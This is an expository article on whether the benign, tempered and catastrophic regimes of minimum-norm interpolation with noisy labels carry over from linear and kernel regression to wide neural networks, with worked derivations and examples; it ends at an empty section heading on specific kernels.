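# Do the benign, tempered and catastrophic regimes of minimum-norm interpolation carry over to neural networks?

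## What are benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting?

In supervised learning, an algorithm takes n training examples, each consisting of an input x (a list of d numbers) and a label y, and returns a function that predicts labels for new inputs. Real labels are noisy because instruments drift and annotators make mistakes. In regression, where labels are real numbers, the usual model is y = f*(x) + ε, where f* is the true function and ε is a random error with mean zero and variance σ². In classification, the usual model changes each label to a wrong class with probability q.

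The Bayes risk, R*, is the lowest test error any predictor can achieve. Because labels are noisy, even f* misses each new label by ε, so R* is σ² under mean squared error. With two classes and q below one half, R* is an error rate of q. A predictor's excess risk is its test error minus R*.

A predictor interpolates if it reproduces every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Overparameterised models, which have more adjustable parameters p than training examples, can usually do this for any labels. The classical safeguard against fitting noise in the labels is a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights by adding a multiple of their squared size to the training error.

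Textbooks warned against going without such a safeguard. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, quotes a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, which says that models with zero training error are "overfit to the training data and will typically generalize poorly". Part of the reasoning came from learning theory, which bounds the gap between training error and test error by the capacity of the model class, roughly its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. A class that can fit pure noise has so much capacity that the bound becomes useless. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain that tighter bounds of this type would not help much, because an interpolator has zero training error and a test error of at least q, so the gap is at least q however large the training set.

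Curth adds a less familiar reason, which is that much of classical statistics measured error at the training inputs, with freshly drawn labels. At those inputs an interpolator predicts the old label, including its noise, and the new label has independent noise, so the expected squared difference is exactly 2σ² for every interpolator. The textbook is right in that setting. Interpolation can only be harmless at new inputs, where the fitted function can behave differently than it does at the training points.

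The capacity argument gives no guarantee of good test accuracy, which is weaker than predicting poor accuracy. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed why the difference matters. When the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, were given random labels, a standard image network fitted every training label, and its test accuracy was at chance. Trained on the true labels without explicit regularisation, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but it classified 85.75% of the test images correctly.

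### The definitions

The three-way classification comes from Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*. They define a learning procedure as a rule that fixes, for every n, which function to output from n examples. Write R_n for its expected test error, averaged over training sets of size n. The regime depends on where R_n goes as n grows:

| Regime | Regression, squared error | Classification into K classes, error rate |
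|---|---|---|
| Benign | lim R_n = R* | lim R_n = R* |
| Tempered | R* < lim R_n < ∞ | R* < lim R_n < 1 − 1/K |
| Catastrophic | lim R_n = ∞ | lim R_n = 1 − 1/K |

A uniformly random guess among K equally common classes has an error of 1 − 1/K, which is 90% for ten classes. A sequence of errors might also have no limit, but Mallinar and colleagues know of no sensible procedure that behaves this way. Their main experimental tool is the noise profile, a plot of the limiting error against the amount of label noise.

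"Tempered" is a very wide category under these definitions. A function that returns the training labels at the training points and zero everywhere else has learned nothing, but it counts as tempered because its squared error is finite. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, object to this and, as several other theoretical papers do, define the regimes differently. They call a classifier tempered if its error against the true function shrinks to zero as the noise level does, and catastrophic if, for some permitted target, that error stays above a constant however little noise there is. The two conventions agree on most well-known cases, but a method that misclassifies 20% of inputs at every noise level is tempered under the first and catastrophic under the second.

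Curth objects that "benign overfitting" is a contradiction in terms, because "overfitting" already means fitting the data so closely that prediction suffers. Curth proposes "benign interpolation" instead, and Sterkenburg and colleagues adopt that wording. The objection is fair as a matter of usage, but no theorem depends on it, and most of the technical literature has kept the older phrase. "Catastrophic overfitting" causes more confusion because it has a second meaning in adversarial training, the practice of training networks on inputs altered to fool them. There it means that a network trained against a fast one-step attack suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks. This second meaning is unrelated to noisy labels or to the limits in the table.

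### Four ways to fit noisy points on a line

All three regimes already appear with a single input variable. The easiest to calculate is one-nearest-neighbour, which predicts at x the label of the closest training input, x′. Its prediction is f*(x′) + ε′, where ε′ is the noise in that one label. Since ε′ has mean zero and is independent of the inputs, the excess risk splits into two parts:

E[(f*(x′) + ε′ − f*(x))²] = E[(f*(x′) − f*(x))²] + σ².

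As the data grow, x′ approaches x, and for a continuous f* the first part vanishes. The second part does not shrink, because each prediction uses only one label, so the label's noise is not averaged out. Excess risk therefore tends to σ² and total test error to 2σ², twice the Bayes risk, so the overfitting is tempered. In two-class classification, the prediction and a fresh label differ when exactly one of them has been flipped, so the error rate tends to 2q(1 − q), which is 18% when 10% of labels are flipped.

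Connecting neighbouring training points with straight segments does somewhat better. At a test point a fraction w of the way between two neighbours, the noise in their labels gives the prediction a variance of σ²(w² + (1 − w)²). Averaged over w from 0 to 1, this is two thirds of σ², so the overfitting is again tempered. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, studied the same construction in d dimensions, with triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues in place of segments, and proved that the limiting excess risk is at most 2σ²/(d + 2).

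Fitting noisy data with a polynomial of full degree is a classic example of catastrophic overfitting. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most n − 1 passes through n points with distinct inputs. The data determine all n of its coefficients (p = n), so it must swing wildly between the points to fit every error. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proved that for a broad class of features, including polynomials, noise alone adds at least σ²n/(p + 1 − n) to the expected excess risk of the minimum-norm fit whenever p ≥ n. At p = n this lower bound is σ²n, which grows without limit as n increases, while at p = 2n it is just under σ². Extra parameters therefore remove this particular obstacle, which is half of the pattern known as double descent, where test error peaks near the smallest model able to interpolate and then falls.

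Benign interpolation of noisy labels in one dimension requires an odd-looking curve. Nadaraya–Watson smoothing with a singular kernel produces one. It predicts at x with a weighted average of all n labels, where example i has weight 1/|x − x_i|^a for some exponent a > 0. The weight goes to infinity as x approaches x_i, so the curve passes through every label, but elsewhere it averages the labels.

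The exponent a determines the type of overfitting. Barzilai and colleagues analyse the classification version in d dimensions and show that the i-th nearest neighbour of x has a weight of roughly i^(−a/d), up to a common factor.

- For a > d these weights have a finite sum, so a few close neighbours decide the outcome and the method is tempered, much like nearest-neighbour prediction.
- At a = d the weights run 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum diverges, though only like log n, so no single label keeps a fixed share of the vote, and yet nearly all the weight still sits on points that close in on x. Noise averages out, the average stays local, and the method is benign, as Devroye, Györfi and Krzyżak proved in 1998.
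- For a < d faraway points keep a fixed share of the weight, and for some target functions the error never drops below a constant. This is catastrophic in Barzilai and colleagues' sense.

Benign overfitting does not require one exact exponent if the average is kept local in another way. In *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018) set all weights beyond a distance h to zero and shrink h at a suitable rate as n grows. With that cutoff, any exponent below d/2 works, and the error falls at the best rate any method can achieve for functions of the same smoothness. The fitted curve follows f* closely, except for a spike at each training point that lets it fit the data exactly. These spikes become so narrow that a new input almost never lands on one.

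### A regime belongs to a procedure and a limit

The three regimes describe how test error behaves as the number of training points n grows, so a single trained model with 12% test error is in none of them. To classify a training procedure, one has to say how it changes with n. For example, polynomial regression with the degree fixed at three stops interpolating once there are more than four points, and its error settles down, but if the degree is n − 1, the error diverges. For neural networks, one likewise has to say whether the width is fixed or grows with the data.

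The definitions also need to specify how the input dimension d changes as the number of training points n grows. In the fixed-dimension limit, d stays constant while n grows, so training points crowd around every possible test point. The harm from overfitting then depends on how much of the input space the wrong labels affect. Linear regression on the raw inputs cannot interpolate noisy labels once n exceeds d, because there are more equations than unknowns. Interpolation requires a richer model, such as a kernel method with infinitely many features or a network that widens as the data grow.

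In the proportional limit, n and d grow together with γ = d/n held fixed. If γ is above 1, even a plain linear model can interpolate the training data at every n. Some theorems instead let d grow faster than n. When the inputs spread evenly over many dimensions, a new input is nearly orthogonal to each training input, so a model can fit a wrong label with little effect on its prediction at the new input.

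Many apparent disagreements between papers come from this choice. Mallinar and colleagues report that real networks are tempered, but they say their findings are compatible with earlier proofs of benign overfitting because most of those proofs keep n below the dimension of the problem. Joining the dots is an example of how both sides can be right. Its limiting excess risk is at most 0.67σ² for d = 1 and about 0.02σ² for d = 100. It is tempered in every fixed dimension, but its excess risk goes to zero if d goes to infinity after n does.

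Mallinar and colleagues reasonably regard the fixed-dimension limit as the realistic one, since collecting more photographs does not add pixels to each photograph. But real training sets are finite. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, and only experiments can settle which idealisation describes it better at that size.

### Which exact fit does training find?

An overparameterised model has infinitely many exact fits, some of them terrible, so its regime depends on which one the training algorithm reaches. For linear models there is a complete answer. Suppose the model predicts w·x, with more weights than examples, and gradient descent on the squared error starts from w = 0. Zhang and colleagues give the argument in a few lines. The gradient of the error on example i is a multiple of x_i, so every step adds some combination of the training inputs to w. If X is the matrix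 with the training inputs as rows, w always has the form Xᵀc for some vector of coefficients c. An exact fit requires Xw = y, hence XXᵀc = y, and when the training inputs are linearly independent this has one solution:

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Any other exact fit is w + v with Xv = 0. Such a v is orthogonal to every training input and therefore to w, so ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², which is larger than ‖w‖². Gradient descent from zero, with small enough steps, therefore converges to the minimum-norm interpolator, even though the training loss has no norm term.

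The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. Suppose we fit a linear model with weights w to a single example, x = (1, 2) and y = 5. Every w on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits exactly, and gradient descent can only move w along the direction (1, 2). If it starts from zero, it stops at the minimum-norm solution, w = (1, 2), whose squared norm is 5. If it starts from (2, −1), which is at right angles to x, it keeps that component and stops at (3, 1), whose squared norm is 10.

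Holzmüller gives a third description of the same fit, as the limit of ridge regression when the penalty shrinks to zero. This is why the literature also calls the fit "ridgeless".

Having the smallest norm does not by itself make a fit predict well. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found a minimum-norm fit with norm about 220 and 1.2% test error. When they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390 and the error halved. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly object to explanations that only describe low-norm fits as "simple", because they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function, in this sense, to good prediction.

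Which fit a neural network reaches in training is mostly an open question. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the ideal answer as a function of the weights that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) minimises among all exact fits, just as it minimises the norm for linear models. Such functions are known for some special cases. For a class of linear networks, which stack several layers but still compute a linear function, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, found a norm-like function that lies between the sum of absolute weights and the Euclidean norm. For networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) proves that gradient flow selects the exact fit with the smallest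 parameter norm, provided that the network is shallow, the training inputs are mutually orthogonal and the starting weights are vanishingly small. These are strong conditions. According to *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020), no explicit function of the parameters captures what gradient flow selects in general, even for a single ReLU neuron.

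## When is the minimum-norm linear fit benign, tempered or catastrophic?

Theorists have almost completely answered this question for linear regression. The regime depends on the number of dimensions per training example and on how evenly the inputs' variance is spread over those dimensions.

### Equal variances in every direction

Suppose that labels follow y = w*·x + ε and that the d coordinates of x are independent, each with mean zero and variance 1. Standard Gaussian inputs are the usual example. The squared length of the true weights, r² = ‖w*‖², measures the strength of the signal. It is also the excess risk of ignoring the inputs and always predicting zero. For this set-up, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the excess risk of the minimum-norm fit in the proportional limit, where γ = d/n stays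 fixed:

- σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1
- r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1

Below γ = 1, the fit is ordinary least squares and does not interpolate. Averaged over the label noise, it recovers w* exactly, so all of its excess risk comes from that noise. When d is much smaller than n, the excess risk is about σ²d/n. As d approaches n, the data determine some combinations of the weights very poorly, and the risk goes to infinity.

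Above γ = 1 the fit interpolates. Substituting y = Xw* + ε into the minimum-norm formula w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y gives

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xw* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε.

The part of the fit that contains w* is the projection of the true weights w* onto the span of the training inputs. That span is a random n-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, so on average the projection keeps a fraction n/d = 1/γ of the squared length of w*. The fit loses the rest, which gives the term r²(1 − 1/γ).

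The part that contains ε has an expected squared length of σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. The entries of XXᵀ are the inner products of the training inputs. If the inputs were exactly orthogonal, each with squared length d, the trace would be n/d, or 1/γ. They overlap a little, which raises the trace to 1/(γ − 1). The increase is large when γ is close to 1, because some combinations of training inputs nearly cancel while the noise in their labels does not, so only very large weights can fit the labels. Adding dimensions makes the inputs more nearly orthogonal, so smaller weights can fit the noise.

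The table shows both terms for r² = 5 and σ² = 1. Predicting zero has an excess risk of 5 in every row. The last column gives the excess risk of ridge regression with the best possible penalty.

| γ = d/n | Lost signal | Fitted noise | Excess risk, minimum norm | Excess risk, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
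| 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.23 | 3.47 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

Here the interpolating fit beats predicting zero only when γ is above 1.25. Its excess risk is lowest at γ = 1.81, where it is still more than three times that of ordinary least squares at γ = 0.5. If the signal is no stronger than the noise (r² ≤ σ²), interpolation never beats predicting zero. Hastie and colleagues also proved that tuned ridge regression does better than the minimum-norm fit at every γ and every signal strength in this setting. The risk of tuned ridge regression also has no peak at γ = 1.

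At γ = 10, the fit barely responds to either the noise or the signal. The expected squared length of its weights is r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) = 0.61, while the true weights have squared length 5. With equal variances, overfitting is never benign for a nonzero signal, because the many dimensions per example needed to make the noise harmless also shrink the fitted signal toward zero.

The peak occurs at finite n and d, not only in the limit. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) calculates the expected risk exactly for Gaussian inputs. The noise term is σ²n/(d − n − 1) once d is at least n + 2, and the expected risk is infinite when d is n − 1, n or n + 1. With 100 examples, the noise term is therefore 100σ² at d = 102 and about 1.01σ² at d = 200.

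Each row of the table is a different task, with the same amount of signal in a different number of dimensions, so reading down the table is not quite the same as making a model bigger. Double descent usually refers to models of different sizes on one task, which Belkin and colleagues also cover. Their example has 100 features and 40 training examples, with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, and the model uses a random subset of the features. Signal in the unused features then acts like extra label noise. Total test error rises from 1.04 with no features to infinity at 39, then falls beyond 41, reaching 0.67 with all 100. The largest model has the lowest error because every feature carries a little signal and the features are chosen without knowing which carry the most. If they could be added in order of usefulness, the best model would have fewer features than examples.

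### Unequal variances and the two effective ranks

Benign overfitting needs a few high-variance directions in the data that carry the signal and a great many low-variance directions that can absorb the noise. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out how many of each are necessary.

Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which are the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Call the top k directions the head and the remaining ones the tail. Two effective ranks describe the tail:

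- r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1}
- R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²

Both ranks equal the number of directions in the tail when those directions have equal variances, and are smaller when the variances are unequal. If one direction dominates the tail, both are close to 1. For example, if one of 100 directions has variance 1 and the other 99 have variance 0.01, then r₀ = 1.99 and R₀ = 3.9. Moving the large direction into the head (k = 1) gives r₁ = R₁ = 99. In general, r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k².

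The cutoff k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant above 1 that depends only on how heavy-tailed the inputs are. In other words, the head ends at the first point where the leftover variance spreads over more directions than there are training examples, by a factor of b. Bartlett and colleagues proved that noise then adds an amount of order

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the excess risk. Their upper and lower bounds agree up to constant factors. If k* is itself as large as a fixed fraction of n, the excess risk stays above a constant multiple of σ².

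The k*/n term is the error from estimating k* weights from n noisy examples, which ordinary least squares would also have. The n/R term is the extra error from interpolation. Benign overfitting therefore requires k* to be much smaller than n and R to be much larger than n.

### How the tail acts as a ridge penalty

The survey *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (2021) gives the clearest account of why the tail has this effect. Split the data matrix X into its head columns X_H and its tail columns X_T. The matrix that the minimum-norm fit has to invert is then

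XXᵀ = X_H X_Hᵀ + X_T X_Tᵀ.

Each diagonal entry of X_T X_Tᵀ is the squared length of one training input's tail. With many small independent contributions this is close to its mean, S = Σ_{i>k} λᵢ. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two different tails. It has mean zero and a standard deviation of S/√R_k, so it is tiny when the tail has many directions. To a good approximation, then, X_T X_Tᵀ is S times the identity matrix, and the fitted weights in the head are

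X_Hᵀ(X_H X_Hᵀ + S·I)⁻¹y.

This is the solution of ridge regression on the head alone, with an implicit penalty of S that comes from the tail's variance.

Ridge regression leaves a residual at each training point, and the weights in the tail interpolate the data by adding that residual back. At a new input they add almost nothing, because the new input's tail is nearly orthogonal to the tail of every training input. The resulting fit resembles the spiky curves that singular kernels produce.

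The approximation fails if one tail direction is too strong, because training inputs then overlap along it. The eigenvalues of X_T X_Tᵀ stay within a constant factor of S when S is much larger than nλ_{k+1}, that is, when r_k is much larger than n. The survey also gives a converse, that r_k must be at least of order n if these eigenvalues reliably stay within a constant factor of one another, so the definition of k* is not just convenient for the proof.

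In *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, Tsigler and Bartlett (2020) extended the analysis to fits with an explicit penalty and found that the penalty adds to S. They also obtained much sharper bounds on the lost signal. In the head, the loss is of order (S/n)² Σ_{i≤k} wᵢ*²/λᵢ, as it would be under a ridge penalty of S. In the tail, the fit recovers almost none of the signal, so all of it, Σ_{i>k} λᵢwᵢ*², goes into the error.

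A large effective rank is therefore not enough. In *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026) state the necessary and sufficient conditions for benign overfitting that earlier work had established for the Euclidean norm. Under these conditions, k*/n and n/R must vanish, the signal in the tail must vanish, and S must be small enough relative to n to leave the signal in the head intact. The noise conditions depend only on the inputs, but the signal conditions depend on the target, so the same inputs can give benign overfitting for one target and not for another.

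### An example with a million weak directions

Take n = 1,000 training examples whose inputs have ten directions of variance 1 and a million directions of variance 0.00001. The signal lies entirely in the ten high-variance directions, again with r² = 5 and σ² = 1.

The total variance of the weak directions is S = 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10, the same as that of the ten strong directions. This makes r₀ = (10 + 10)/1 = 20, far below n. As k increases, rₖ stays below 20 until all ten strong directions are in the head, then jumps to r₁₀ = 10/0.00001 = 1,000,000. So k* = 10, provided that b is below 1,000. R₁₀ is also 1,000,000 because the weak directions all have the same variance.

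The noise terms are k*/n = 0.01 and n/R = 0.001, which add up to 0.011. If we knew which ten directions were strong and ran ordinary least squares on those alone, the error from noise would be 10/989, or about 0.010. Fitting every noisy label exactly adds only about 0.001 to that error.

The lost signal adds even less to the excess risk. For each strong weight, the data term is about n × 1 = 1,000 and the ridge penalty is 10, so the fit multiplies the weight by about 1,000/1,010. This shrinkage of about 1% adds an error of about 0.01% of the signal's variance, or 0.0005 when r² = 5. The total excess risk is between 0.011 and 0.012, compared with 5 for predicting zero.

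To see how label noise affects predictions on new inputs, suppose the label of one training example is too high by 1. The tail of that example's input has a squared length of about 10, so adding 0.1 times the tail to the weights raises the prediction there by 0.1 × 10 = 1, which fits the wrong label. The inner product of this tail with a new input's tail is typically about √(1,000,000 × 0.00001²) = 0.01, so the error in the new prediction is about 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. All 1,000 labels are noisy, but their errors have random signs, so the squared errors add to 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001, which is again n/R.

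Changing the tail breaks the example in different ways:

- **Fewer weak directions.** With 2,000 in place of a million, Holzmüller's lower bound gives an excess risk of at least 0.99, whatever their variance.
- **Larger weak variances.** If a million directions have variance 0.001, then S is 1,000 and the implicit penalty is as strong as the data. The strong weights shrink by half and the fit loses a quarter of the signal, or 1.25. The noise cost is still tiny.
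- **Signal in the wrong place.** If the whole signal moves to the million weak directions with its variance unchanged, the excess risk is close to 5, because the fit barely learns those directions.

In the case with larger weak variances, the interpolator is over-regularised even though it has no explicit penalty. Tsigler and Bartlett show that a negative ridge penalty can then help by cancelling part of S. An explicit penalty of −800 would leave a net penalty of 200 and reduce the excess risk from about 1.25 to about 0.18. The resulting fit no longer interpolates. The best fit here has a negative penalty, which puts it on the opposite side of interpolation from ordinary ridge regression, even though zero training error is often seen as the extreme of overfitting.

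### Why a fixed ratio rules out benign overfitting

The effective rank R cannot exceed the number of directions, d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared sum of the d − k tail variances is at most d − k times the sum of their squares, so R_k ≤ d − k ≤ d. The interpolation term n/R is therefore at least n/d = 1/γ. In the proportional limit γ is constant, so this term cannot go to zero, whatever the variances are.

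The bound of Bartlett and colleagues contains unspecified constants, but a short argument avoids them and covers every exact linear fit, not only the minimum-norm one. Let w be any weights that fit the data exactly, and let v = w − w* be their error. Since Xw = y = Xw* + ε, we have Xv = ε. We then rescale the principal directions so that each has variance 1, and write W for the rescaled data matrix and u for the rescaled error. The excess risk is then ‖u‖², and the constraint becomes Wu = ε.

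The shortest u that satisfies this constraint has squared length εᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹ε. Its average over the noise is σ² times the sum of the reciprocals of the n eigenvalues of WWᵀ. The expected average of these eigenvalues is d, because each rescaled input has expected squared length d. The sum of the reciprocals of n positive numbers is at least n divided by their average, so the expected excess risk is at least σ²n/d.

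Even knowing the true signal does not avoid this. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) introduces an ideal interpolator that knows w* and only has to fit the noise in the least damaging way. The paper calls its remaining error the "fundamental price of interpolation". Holzmüller's bound, σ²n/(d + 1 − n), is sharper than the simple one above and tends to σ²/(γ − 1) in the proportional limit, which is exactly the noise term in the formula for equal variances. So inputs with equal variances absorb noise as well as any inputs can, and they fail to be benign at large γ entirely because signal is lost.

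By these bounds, a linear model needs d to be about 101 times n to keep the error added by fitting the noise below 1% of σ². For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is roughly five million features.

For the fit to be tempered, its excess risk must also stay finite. Hastie and colleagues' formula for unequal variances guarantees this when γ stays away from 1 and the variances stay between two fixed positive bounds. The lower bound matters because the minimum-norm fit hardly uses directions with almost no variance, where even a large weight would barely change the predictions. If n directions have variance 1 and another n have almost none, the fit behaves as if γ were 1, although it is 2.

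Under that condition, the minimum-norm fit in the proportional limit is tempered for any fixed γ above 1 and catastrophic at γ = 1. It is never benign when the labels are noisy.

### Where linear regression can be benign

There are two ways out. The dimension can grow faster than the sample size, or it can be infinite from the start.

When the dimension grows, the requirements for benign overfitting are fairly loose. Bartlett and colleagues study inputs whose variances fall off exponentially, which alone leaves effectively few directions over which to spread the noise. They then add a small, equal amount of variance to each of the d directions. Overfitting becomes benign exactly when d/n goes to infinity and the total added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. Too much added variance acts as a heavy ridge penalty and suppresses the signal. If the added variance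 is exponentially small, the original variances exceed it in a number of directions proportional to n, so the head has too many directions to estimate from n samples.

With infinitely many dimensions and a fixed spectrum, the condition for benign overfitting is much easier to break. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the spectrum λᵢ = 1/(i^α ln^u(i + 1)) is benign if and only if α = 1 and u > 1, where α sets the main rate of decay and u sets a logarithmic correction.

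The effective ranks show why the window is so narrow:

- If α is below 1, the variances have an infinite sum, so the inputs would have infinite expected squared length.
- If α is above 1, the variance beyond direction k is about k^(1−α)/(α − 1), up to logarithmic factors that cancel in the ratio. Dividing by λ_{k+1} gives r_k ≈ k/(α − 1). For r_k to reach bn, k must be proportional to n, so k*/n never goes to zero. Power-law kernels fall into this case.
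- If α = 1 and u > 1, the sum is just barely finite, and r_k grows like k ln k. The cutoff k* is then of order n/ln n, and both k*/n and n/R shrink like 1/ln n.

Even inside the window, overfitting becomes benign very slowly as n grows. With a million training examples, 1/ln n is still about 7%. Natural data are also unlikely to have an exact exponent with a logarithmic correction. Bartlett and colleagues consider the infinite-dimensional case unusual and regard a large but finite dimension, with constant or slowly decaying variances, as the typical setting for benign overfitting.

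### Four boundaries to test on networks

It is not obvious that any of this applies to neural networks. The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent coordinates, and they point out that the features of a very wide network do not satisfy this. Hastie and colleagues add that a network learns its features from the data, while their models take the features as given. But the linear theory does make four predictions definite enough to test:

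- **The peak at the interpolation threshold.** Fitting noisy labels with barely enough parameters should be catastrophic, and a good ridge penalty should remove the peak. For a network, the threshold is harder to locate than d = n, since it depends on the architecture and on how long training runs.
- **The eigenvalue tail.** Overfitting should be benign only if a small head carries the signal and the remaining variance spreads over far more than n directions. In a network the relevant variances are those of its internal features, which may change during training.
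- **Dimension against sample size.** Adding data at a fixed ratio d/n should never make the cost of fitting noise vanish. A network can gain parameters without any change in its input dimension, so it is an open question which of the two numbers plays the role of d.
- **The choice of norm.** All the formulas above belong to the Euclidean norm. With equal-variance Gaussian inputs and a target that uses few coordinates, the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights has an error of about σ²/log(d/n), according to a result that Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, recover by a new route, so it is benign as d/n grows, just where the Euclidean fit loses the signal. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) warns that for this norm the outcome can differ between Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs.

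## What happens to the regimes in kernel regression and very wide networks?

Under suitable conditions, a very wide network behaves throughout training like linear regression on a fixed set of nonlinear features, so most of the linear theory applies. The regime depends mainly on how fast the eigenvalues of the corresponding kernel decay and on how the sample size compares with the input dimension.

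### How a wide network becomes a linear model

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x),

where φ is the activation function and the weights start at random values of ordinary size. Suppose that training has to change the output at some input by 1. If every wⱼ moves by about 1/√m in the helpful direction, each unit changes the sum by about 1/√m. The m changes add up to about √m, and the factor in front turns this into 1. The wider the network, the less each weight has to move.

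Because the weights barely move, a first-order expansion around the starting weights θ₀ describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is nonlinear in x but linear in θ. The p entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), one per parameter, are fixed features of x. Training is linear regression on these features, with θ − θ₀ as the weights. The weights start at zero, so gradient descent converges to the exact fit with the smallest ‖θ − θ₀‖, as it does for any linear model.

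This is lazy training. Its predictions depend on the features only through their inner products, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), which define the neural tangent kernel. If the network starts out computing zero everywhere, the minimum-norm fit is

f̂(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y,

where K(X, X) is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and K(x, X) is the row of values between x and each training input. This is ridgeless kernel regression. As the width goes to infinity, the randomness of the starting weights averages out, and K approaches a fixed function that depends only on the architecture. Barzilai and Shamir (2023), in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, cite bounds showing that a network with suitable starting weights and learning rate typically stays within about 1/√m of its linear approximation for the whole of training.

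A last step connects this to the linear theory. Mercer's theorem splits a kernel into a sum,

K(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢ ψᵢ(x) ψᵢ(x′),

where the eigenfunctions ψᵢ have mean square 1 over the input distribution and are uncorrelated with one another. Kernel regression is therefore linear regression on the features √λᵢ ψᵢ(x), of which there are usually infinitely many. The eigenvalues λᵢ play the part that the variances of the inputs played before.

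### Three regimes from the eigenvalues

Mallinar and colleagues calculated the limiting test error of ridgeless kernel regression for a fixed kernel as n grows:

| Eigenvalues λᵢ | Limiting test error | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(i logᵃ i) with a > 1 | σ² | Benign |
| i^(−α) with α > 1 | ασ² | Tempered |
| i^(−log i), or any faster decay | ∞ | Catastrophic |

The first row covers the narrow set of cases that Bartlett and colleagues had found to be benign in linear regression. The other two rows divide the remaining cases, which the earlier theorem had classed only as not benign, into tempered and catastrophic. Power laws cover the whole range between benign and catastrophic, from nearly benign when α is just above 1 to nearly catastrophic when α is large. Mallinar and colleagues expect any decay slower than all these power laws to be benign and any decay faster than all of them to be catastrophic,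 but they don't prove this in general. With a fixed positive ridge penalty, the fit is benign in all three rows.

The calculation starts from a formula for the test error that several groups had derived with methods from statistical physics. Write vᵢ for the coefficient of the target on ψᵢ. Then the test error is approximately

E₀ · (Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ²), with Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) and E₀ = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²).

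Lᵢ is the fraction of the i-th coefficient that the fit recovers. The number κ acts as an implicit ridge penalty and is determined by the condition that the Lᵢ add up to n. As n grows, κ goes to zero and each Lᵢ goes to 1, so the lost signal vanishes and only E₀σ² is left.

The size of E₀ depends on how sharply the Lᵢ drop from 1 to 0. If n of them were 1 and the rest 0, their squares would also add up to n and E₀ would be infinite. If many of them are small fractions, the squares add up to much less than n and E₀ is close to 1. The drop is sharper when the eigenvalues decay faster, because slow decay spreads the fit over many directions with small Lᵢ.

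For λᵢ = i^(−α), we have Lᵢ = 1/(1 + κi^α). When n is large, integrals approximate both sums well. Substituting x = κ^(1/α) i gives

Σ Lᵢ ≈ κ^(−1/α) I₁ and Σ Lᵢ² ≈ κ^(−1/α) I₂,

where I₁ = ∫₀^∞ dx/(1 + x^α) and I₂ = ∫₀^∞ dx/(1 + x^α)². Mallinar and colleagues evaluate the two integrals in closed form and remark that the simple answer suggests a simpler route. Integration by parts provides one:

I₁ = ∫₀^∞ αx^α/(1 + x^α)² dx = α(I₁ − I₂).

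So I₂ = (1 − 1/α) I₁. The first sum equals n, so the second equals n(1 − 1/α) and the denominator of E₀ is n/α. This gives E₀ = α, a limiting test error of ασ², and an excess risk of (α − 1)σ².

### Laplace, ReLU and Gaussian kernels

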